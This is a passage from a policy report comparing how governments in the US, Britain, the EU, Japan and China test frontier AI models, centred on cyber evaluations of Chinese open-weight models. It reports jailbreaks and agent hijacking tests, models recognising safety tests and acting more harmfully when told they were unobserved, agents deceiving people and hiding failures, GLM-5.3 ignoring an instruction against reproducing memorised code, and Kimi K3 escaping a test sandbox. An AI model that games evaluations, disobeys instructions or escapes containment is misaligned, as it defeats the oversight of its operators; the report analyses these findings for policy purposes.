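For some dangers, the US government can use experts outside CAISI. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment. The tests examine whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. CAISI could not easily hire people with the knowledge these tests require, and a private tester would have trouble even getting permission to write the questions.

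The nuclear experts also worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that recognises dangerous nuclear questions. The method is now reaching other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. A classifier is a better result than a score because companies can install it.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a process for testing models before release. It mostly concerns hacking. Asia Society describes how it should work:

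1. The security agencies, working with CAISI, build a classified benchmark for advanced hacking abilities.
2. They use it to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The government encourages the developer of such a model to hand it over for up to 30 days before release.
4. The agencies assess whether the model would give attackers an advantage over defenders, or create some other threat to national security.

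Thirty days is about twice as long as the British institute's standard tests take, and enough for some of the slower ones. But developers don't have to take part, and the order gives no agency a general power to block a release.

Publishing the benchmark could reveal what American agencies know about breaking into computers, and would help developers train models to pass it. But while it stays secret, developers can't easily predict whether their next models will be covered, and outside researchers can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. Officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations while they implement the order.

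Asia Society's main objection is that the process is too narrow. A model could be bad at hacking and still help someone make a biological virus, or act in ways its developer couldn't control. The Energy Department's nuclear tests cover one of the gaps, but the order does not set up an equivalent for the others.

The process is formally voluntary, but the government has other ways to influence a release. In July, people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report, adds that officials had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases by private companies. Both accounts could be true if the companies complied with requests they could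 legally have refused.

In another case the government used its legal powers under export-control law to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that foreign adversaries might get round the model's safeguards. Export controls can quickly stop a dangerous model from spreading abroad, but they are poorly suited to safety because they restrict users by nationality. An American criminal could do as much damage with the model as a foreign one.

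By October the administration was moving towards firmer rules. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Reporting helps the government respond to incidents, but it doesn't give CAISI models to test beforehand.

### Legal power in Brussels

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations, or knows that it will. The law presumes that such a model could pose a "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for large-scale dangers.

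If a developer's documents don't give the Commission the information it asked for, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The office can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. The Act allowed the Commission to use these powers from 2 August 2026.

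The European route is the only one of the three in which the tester doesn't need the developer's permission. Its main weakness is that the law mostly concerns models already on the European market, so the AI Office is more likely to investigate a released model than to test one before release. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly makes up for this. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of its release, and in many cases to let outside evaluators examine the model.

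The AI Office also needs staff who can judge what it receives. In 2024 the Commission planned an office of about 140 people, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists. Even fully staffed, it would have far fewer than 140 testers. Much of its work is writing guidance and answering legal questions, which CAISI and UK AISI mostly don't have to do.

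The Commission therefore decided to buy some of the expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for six contracts for technical help with AI safety, worth about €9 million in total. Four dealt with particular dangers: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The other two covered wider social risks and software for testing agents. The whole tender was worth less than a tenth of the extra money Britain gave UK AISI in October 2026.

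Contractors can supply a trained team for a subject the AI Office has never worked on. But few specialists know how to test models for biological weapons risks, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to again. The AI Office needs enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor's test is too easy. Otherwise it could end up like a Chinese cyberspace office that has to rely on outside testers to check a company's evidence.

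### How different China is

Western governments, like China's, sometimes rely on testers they do not employ directly. The American government owns its nuclear laboratories, but companies and university-led groups run them under contract, and most of their scientists are not civil servants. The laboratories resemble the Chinese state-affiliated institutes in this respect, although the American laboratories have decades of experience with classified work.

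Britain also pays outside researchers. UK AISI's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams, an average of up to about £450,000 each. A separate £5 million fund offers grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to also help private British testing firms grow, for instance by setting requirements for tests of AI in critical infrastructure. An accreditation body could then certify firms that met those requirements. They also warn the institute against becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and are already busy.

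In China, officials at the CAC and its local offices make the registration decisions, even if outsiders do the technical work. The EU AI Office could work similarly, with officials holding the power and contractors running many of the tests.

UK AISI and CAISI differ most clearly from CAICT in their funding. CAICT earns money from testing and certification, while taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so neither loses a customer when a developer dislikes its result. The two Western institutes still depend on developers for access to models. A company that feels badly treated could stop sharing its models, and that risk could make an institute reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. But the institute could still pay its staff if one company withdrew, and the public would probably hear about the withdrawal.

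The Western institutes also see more of the strongest models before release. American companies have let UK AISI and CAISI test models that only a small group could use. Shanghai AI Laboratory usually has to wait until a rival's model is public. A request from a Chinese ministry might change this quickly, just as a White House request changed Britain's access in September.

China imposes more compulsory requirements on AI developers than Britain or the United States, neither of which has a general duty comparable to registration. But the tests required for registration mostly check for banned content, so Chinese developers may never have to test their models for the worst dangers, such as help with weapons and hacking. British and American tests do cover these dangers, but developers can refuse them.

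## What outside tests of Chinese models found

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop outsiders from testing the model. In 2026, government teams in Britain, the United States and Japan tested Chinese models this way, as did several private groups. Their results provide a rough check on the Chinese institutes. If foreigners could discover that a Chinese model was good at hacking or easy to misuse, CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could have too.

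### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in Britain

In July 2026 UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It covers two models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The testers first set 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, and graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen required only a technical background, while eight would normally take someone with at least ten years in cybersecurity. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

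The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which UK AISI calls "The Last Ones". Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Anthropic model. UK AISI treated these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because the test used only a few simulated networks. A model that gets stuck halfway may also be good at hacking but bad at long tasks.

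Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again. The Chinese models also cost less to use. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

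Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. A Chinese institute could have worked just as fast, since the model was already available as a paid service.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that still has it, along with the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Software then runs the attack and checks which of 16 abilities it achieves, from triggering the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses.

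The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores Kimi K3 at 32% on this test and GLM-5.2 at 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level, running the attacker's own code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, so the other nine averaged about 15. The best run matters more than the average to an attacker who can try ten times. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. They also warned that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

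The institutes said they could run only a limited set of tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for most developers to run on their own machines, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI. The institutes based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### How CAISI measures the gap

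CAISI began publishing assessments of Chinese models almost a year before Kimi K3. Its first study of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI said Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model available at its release. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, was about eight months behind the best American models. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed by then, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

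CAISI compares models that took different tests by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. CAISI can then look up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score.

The number of months depends heavily on what the testers include. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking, while UK AISI's figure of five months covers only short hacking tasks. Neither figure is wrong, but a minister who saw only one could misjudge how long there was to prepare.

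The most detailed of these studies is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with overall abilities close to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented, so Z.ai could not have added extra filters for the test.

CAISI also used tests that developers had never seen. On a popular public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test, in which the model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 42% and 61%. The wider gap on the private test could mean that GLM-5.2 had trained on material resembling the public problems, though the private test may be harder in ways that suit Opus. Shanghai AI Laboratory takes most of its questions on severe risks from public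 collections, so it would have more difficulty detecting whether a model had trained on similar material.

### When GLM-5.2 refuses

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability.

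This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests on its list. The wording probably explains the difference, because CAISI wrote those requests to make the criminal purpose obvious. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a crime. A real criminal would presumably leave out the purpose too.

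GLM-5.2 did better in other respects. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers to forbidden questions less detailed. CAISI tried 31 published methods of hijacking an agent through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted CAISI's custom-made attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether these answers were correct, so some of the detail may have been useless.

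CAICT had already reported by early April 2026 that agents on phones and other devices often failed to refuse harmful tasks. Readers could have guessed from this how GLM-5.2 would behave, but CAICT's tests could not confirm it because they covered different products.

### Four tests of GLM-5.3

Between mid-September and the end of October 2026, four foreign organisations published tests of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had held back for two weeks in August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

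Twelve days later, Anthropic, whose products compete with Z.ai's, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The study reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report.

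Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out an attack from start to finish. It built 13 scenarios from real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, move between machines and recover when something went wrong. GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

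Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was strongest on short, self-contained technical tasks. The later GLM-5.3 could write its own tools, repair them when they failed and use them to extract data from the target.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also looked at how the model reached its answers. One test asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had made some use of the original code from memory. That broke no rule, but it meant the test partly measured recall. When Irregular told the model not to write out memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway, and it would still have received full credit from a tester who marked only the final answers.

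The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute nearly made a more basic error. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a newspaper report on the institute's findings, reports that GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2. The testers were suspicious, so they read the records and found that the model had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning and reran the test, and GLM-5.3 scored 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 under the new settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 in a comparison run.

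If the institute had published the first result, Japanese companies would have read that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless. The same could happen at CAICT or any other laboratory, and people are less likely to check a low score when the customer is hoping for one.

After the correction, the Japanese score was close to Z.ai's own. In August Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, or about 8.7 out of 16, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers normally allowed one. On this test, at least, the score Z.ai published roughly matched what foreign governments later found.

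The scores don't mean that GLM-5.3 can break into an up-to-date browser. The Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, without Chrome's other protections. All 41 flaws were public, so the model's training data may have included solutions to some of them.

### What Chinese testers had already published

The table sets the main foreign findings beside what Chinese bodies or the developers themselves had made public.

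| Model | Outside finding | Published in China |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, September: best open-weight model at hacking, about four months behind. Irregular, October: completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios | Z.ai, August: 54.4% on ExploitBench and a warning about the model's hacking ability |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI, July to August: completed a 32-step attack in 1 of 10 runs; no full exploits on 41 flaws | No known result from CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory |
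| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, July: four to seven months behind in hacking. SaferAI: no refusals | Z.ai, June: coding scores, but nothing on hacking, hijacking or safeguards |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, May: about eight months behind overall | DeepSeek, April: its own estimate of how far it trailed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | CAISI, November 2025: most capable Chinese model at release | Shanghai laboratory, February 2026: risk tests that included Moonshot |
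| DeepSeek models of 2025 | CAISI, September 2025: behind in performance and security | Shanghai laboratory, July 2025: named results for R1 and V3 on hacking, biology and deception |

The Shanghai laboratory was about two months ahead of CAISI on DeepSeek's 2025 models and covered more kinds of danger. But its last big update came out in February 2026, before any of the four newest models in the table existed, and those models improved quickly. CAICT planned a round of tests for June and July 2026 and may well have included GLM-5.2, but it usually publishes safety scores without naming the models. The most useful Chinese information on the newest models came from Z.ai.

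Z.ai ran trials of GLM-5.3 with researchers from two state universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, and with security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials mainly produced a list of flaws in other people's software. Z.ai chose the partners and announced the results, so an institute that wanted to contradict the company would have needed to run its own test.

Cost probably did not stop the institutes from running such tests. The Japanese testers put the cost of running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks at $679, with about 74 hours of recorded running time. ASPI partly blames American export controls for the safety problems of Chinese models, arguing that laboratories short of chips use them to build models and neglect safety testing. A chip shortage may deter a developer from running months of safety experiments, but any institute with a few good engineers could afford ExploitBench.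 A shortage of such engineers, or reluctance to embarrass a leading Chinese company, would be a better explanation, though there is no direct evidence for either.

Concordia AI, which ran the Shanghai laboratory's biology tests, could fill part of the gap with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform compares what Chinese and foreign models can do in dangerous areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and how well their safeguards work. Regular comparisons would be more useful to a regulator than a long report once or twice a year. However, Concordia AI is private, so its platform is better evidence of expertise in China than of expertise inside the state's institutes.

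### The missing safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, tried to count how often Chinese developers publish safety tests. It examined 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the count:

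| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases examined | 857 | 100% |
| Published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some information about safety but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

Chinese companies may have run many safety tests on these 813 models and kept the results private. Any developer that registered a public chatbot with the CAC under the current rules must have tested it for banned content. The count also includes releases from 2021 and 2022, when few developers anywhere published safety results, and it probably includes many minor variants of the same model. Without a matching count for American companies, it is hard to say how unusual the Chinese figure is.

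The count is still a problem for outsiders who need to choose a model. A company in Brazil or Indonesia can't see the CAC's files, and CAICT's certificates, without scores, give it little information about hacking or biology. Private groups are starting to fill the gap. On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as a way to help users and decision-makers choose. The index measures much the same balance as CAICT's two safety scores, but ranks models publicly.

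### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Neo Research, a small laboratory in Singapore, examined this in June 2026 for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It used a test that Anthropic had developed, which puts a model in a made-up situation where someone threatens its goals or intends to shut it down. The researchers looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

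| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

Chinese models had risen from almost zero within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told Chow that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model" once people are using it.

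It is less clear how often recognising a test changed a model's answer. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* treats the 60% for Kimi K2.6 as the share of cases in which the model both recognised the test and changed its answer, but Chow describes evaluation awareness as recognition alone. A model can recognise that a scenario is fictional without changing its answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably invented, but did not consistently act on this.

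A year earlier, the Shanghai laboratory had told DeepSeek-R1 whether anyone was watching, and the model gave more harmful answers when told that nobody was. The models Neo Research tested had to infer whether they were being watched, as they would in a real safety test.

Evaluation awareness undermines some results more than others. If GLM-5.3 builds a working attack, that shows it is capable of doing so, whether or not it recognised the test. A refusal or a low score is less conclusive, because the model may have responded that way only because it recognised the test. Awareness is therefore a bigger problem for CAICT's certificates and China's registration tests, which reward good behaviour, than for foreign tests of hacking ability. It also weakens reassuring foreign findings, such as CAISI's results on hijacking. Because Claude had the highest awareness score, American developers' safety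 results deserve at least as much suspicion.

In September 2026 Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid their failures or tried to get round restrictions, according to AsiaOne. Reuters found no evidence of agents independently escaping their operators' control. However, the OECD's AI incident database entry *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that Kimi K3 got out of a closed test environment in Britain without doing direct harm.

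### Judging a rival's models

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which is supposed to help American companies sell their products. In its first DeepSeek study, CAISI assessed the models' cost and popularity as well as their security, and presented Chinese censorship as a possible risk to American national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later used the joint results for Kimi K3 to declare American dominance in AI. CAISI therefore has a reason to publish tests that make Chinese models look weak or unsafe.

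The choice of what to publish is probably a bigger concern than the scores. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing evaluations while they set up the new testing process, yet it published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September. The exception may be justified, because anyone can download these models and defenders need to know about them quickly. But it leaves the public better informed about the faults of Chinese models than about those of unreleased American ones.

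The individual scores look fairly trustworthy. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's own tests on GLM-5.2 to check that it had set up the model properly. For mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5 to 10%. It also gave GLM-5.3 a higher ExploitBench score than Z.ai had claimed, which suggests it wasn't trying to make a competitor look weak. Exaggerating the danger could also serve American interests, since it strengthens the case for keeping Chinese models out of the market. The best evidence against such exaggeration is that Japan's institute got a similar result and had no leading model of its own to protect, although Japan is an American ally.

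Anthropic's findings call for more caution because the company sells access to closed models and could benefit commercially from its criticism that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Irregular's testers met no refusals, which supports Anthropic's main claim. The contrast with Claude has less support because only Anthropic measured Claude in this way.

Chinese institutes also have interests, since CAICT's ministry and the Shanghai laboratory's city government both want China's AI industry to grow. A Chinese report that GLM-5.3 was very useful to criminals could have helped foreign governments justify a ban. The institutes might prefer to tell officials privately, and if they did, the table above underestimates them. But the Shanghai laboratory named DeepSeek and Alibaba models that did badly in 2025, so these interests don't always prevent publication.

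Each side can check the other's tests of open-weight models. The Shanghai laboratory could run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 with Inspect, British software it already uses. CAISI built its version of the test on the same software. If the Shanghai score were close to the American and Japanese ones, Chinese officials would have less reason to dismiss the foreign results as propaganda. If the scores were far apart, the laboratories could compare their settings, as the Japanese testers did with their two runs.

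## Speed and durability compared

CAICT had been testing AI for five years when Britain and the United States opened their AI safety institutes in November 2023. Despite this head start, CAICT published its first safety results on large models only about six weeks before UK AISI did, and China's first broad tests for severe risks came out 14 months after Britain's.

### Four milestones

| Milestone | China | Britain | United States |
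|---|---|---|---|
| First AI tests by a standing body | 2018 (CAICT) | By May 2024 (UK AISI) | By October 2024 (US AI Safety Institute) |
| First published safety results on large models | April 2024 (CAICT) | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| First published tests for severe risks | July 2025 (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| First leading model tested before release, with published results | None known | October 2024 | October 2024 |

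Slightly different definitions would change three of the four rows. NIST, the measurement agency that houses the American centre, has tested companies' face-recognition software since the early 2000s. If those tests count, the United States was the first to test AI, by more than a decade. CAICT's early tests also mostly covered ordinary products, so it would be unfair to count them and leave out NIST's.

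The date of China's first severe-risk tests is also debatable. In February 2024 Shanghai AI Laboratory published SALAD-Bench, which includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Counting it as a severe-risk test would be generous, but would put China three months ahead of Britain. SALAD-Bench mainly measures whether a model gives a harmful answer, so a model that gave useless instructions for making a virus would do badly on it without being very dangerous. UK AISI's tests of May 2024 and the laboratory's own tests of July 2025 also examined what models could do.

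The last row leaves out a test that UK AISI ran on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, because the institute did not publish a full report on the test. It also leaves out Chinese registration, which happens before launch but relies largely on developers' own tests for banned content.

### Counting the months

CAICT was founded in 1957, long before large models existed, so it is fairer to measure speed from the date a body decided to test them, though that date is harder to establish. CAICT launched its first test platform for large models in June 2022. Shanghai AI Laboratory set up a joint centre with CAICT in July 2023, with the evaluation of large models as one of its five subjects. The British government announced a taskforce on these models in April 2023 and later turned it into UK AISI. The American government created its institute to test large models in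 November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, so its founding date can also serve as the date of the decision.

| Achievement | Months from founding | Months from the decision to test large models |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT: first AI tests (2018) | About 730 | Four years before the decision |
| CAICT: safety results (April 2024) | About 800 | 22 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory: severe risks (July 2025) | About 60 | 24 |
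| UK AISI: first tests, safety results and severe risks (May 2024) | 6 | 13 |
| UK AISI: test before release (October 2024) | 11 | 18 |
| US institute: first tests, including one before release (October 2024) | 11 | 11 |
| US institute: safety results and severe risks (November 2024) | 12 | 12 |

CAICT took more than 130 times as long as UK AISI to publish safety results, counting from its founding, but less than twice as long counting from the decision to test. Even the 22 months in the second count may overstate CAICT's delay, since it may have decided to test the safety of large models some time after it began testing their abilities.

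This comparison counts from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and every government could see that large models mattered. Using the same date for each country avoids guessing when its government decided to act. China took 17 months to publish safety results, Britain 18 and the United States 24. For results on severe risks, Britain took 18 months, the United States 24 and China 32.

An existing academy seems to save time mainly on tests that resemble the ones it already runs. CAICT had people who could write questions about bias or pornography, recruit companies and score the answers. It had no obvious advantage in testing whether a model could break into a network or help with a virus, and would have had to look for specialists, as UK AISI did. UK AISI could also offer those specialists higher pay and the chance to work on unreleased models.

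Priorities may explain the Chinese delay just as well as skills do. AI Frontiers notes that China had done little work on deception, uncontrolled AI research or biological and chemical weapons before the Shanghai results. Once the laboratory took up these subjects, it could use British software and public question sets, so its speed was partly due to earlier work by other institutes.

### A change of government or policy

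UK AISI opened under Rishi Sunak and has continued under two more prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Its American counterpart opened under Joe Biden and has continued under Donald Trump.

| Date | Body | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain | "Safety" becomes "Security" in the institute's name |
| June 2025 | United States | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| Second half of 2025 | Britain | The founding director leaves and an interim director takes over |
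| April 2026 | United States | The Commerce Department drops its chosen director and appoints another |
| July 2026 | United States | The new director resigns |
| July 2026 | Britain | The government scraps the institute's parent department |
| August 2026 | Britain | The institute gets a new director |
| Autumn 2026 | United States | CAISI gets a third name |

Britain's renaming of its AI institute changed little. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that the team did not work on free speech or decide what counted as bias (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). He seems to have been right, since the institute went on testing for hacking and biological weapons.

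The loss of its department could have been much worse for the AI Security Institute. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The prime minister's new office also has an AI taskforce, according to the government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The move may have given the institute more influence. At the end of November, the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which its two directors addressed to him personally.

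This closeness would be a weakness under a prime minister who disliked the institute. No act of Parliament created UK AISI, so a government could close it without a vote. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

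The institute has strong political support for now. In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government had to keep enough expertise to understand AI risks for itself and could not rely only on the companies (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). But a later minister could disagree and withdraw that support without repealing any law.

The American centre also has no law of its own. Its first renaming left it inside NIST. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The centre was renamed again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *What is Super Intelligence?*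 (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated since the order, says that the agency is revising its communications to use the term.

The centre has a new name, but its job is largely the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main contact in the government, a role it has had since June 2025. The centre still tests models under voluntary agreements and concentrates on hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

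The lack of a leader is more serious. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, but switched to Chris Fall before Burns's hiring was complete, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned three months later. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

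By then, officials at the centre had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass companies. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more attention and money, roughly as happened to UK AISI when it moved closer to the prime minister. But members of Congress began asking in August why the American centre had stopped publishing reports on some AI systems, and nobody has reported a similar silence in Britain.

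A law might protect the US testing centre better. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A president would find it much harder to abolish a regulator created by Congress than to rename a centre set up by a commerce secretary. But none of the proposals is law, and a new regulator could start with new staff instead of keeping the present testers.

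CAICT's survival does not depend on elections, and it is half a century older than its parent ministry, MIIT, which dates from 2008. But the Chinese government reorganises its institutes, sometimes drastically. In 1999 it overhauled 242 industrial research institutes and turned many of them into companies. In 2011 the Party and the State Council began another reform, which sorted public institutions by function. Those doing government work were supposed to join the government, those selling ordinary commercial services were supposed to become companies, and those serving the public could keep their status. CAICT charges companies for tests, which puts it close to the commercial group. It has kept its status, and its work for MIIT probably makes a forced conversion unlikely.

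Chinese priorities can also change without any reorganisation. An early draft of TC260's technical document on generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception and biological weapons. The first draft of the national standard based on that document left these risks out. All the bodies involved survived, but the process did not produce a compulsory test for biological weapons.

Foreign governments can also disrupt an evaluator's work. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which stops anyone under American jurisdiction from supplying the academy with technology. AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage scientific contact even where the rules allow it. A British tester faces no such restriction on American chips or models, although the White House showed in September 2026 that it could interrupt British access in other ways.

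### When the testers leave

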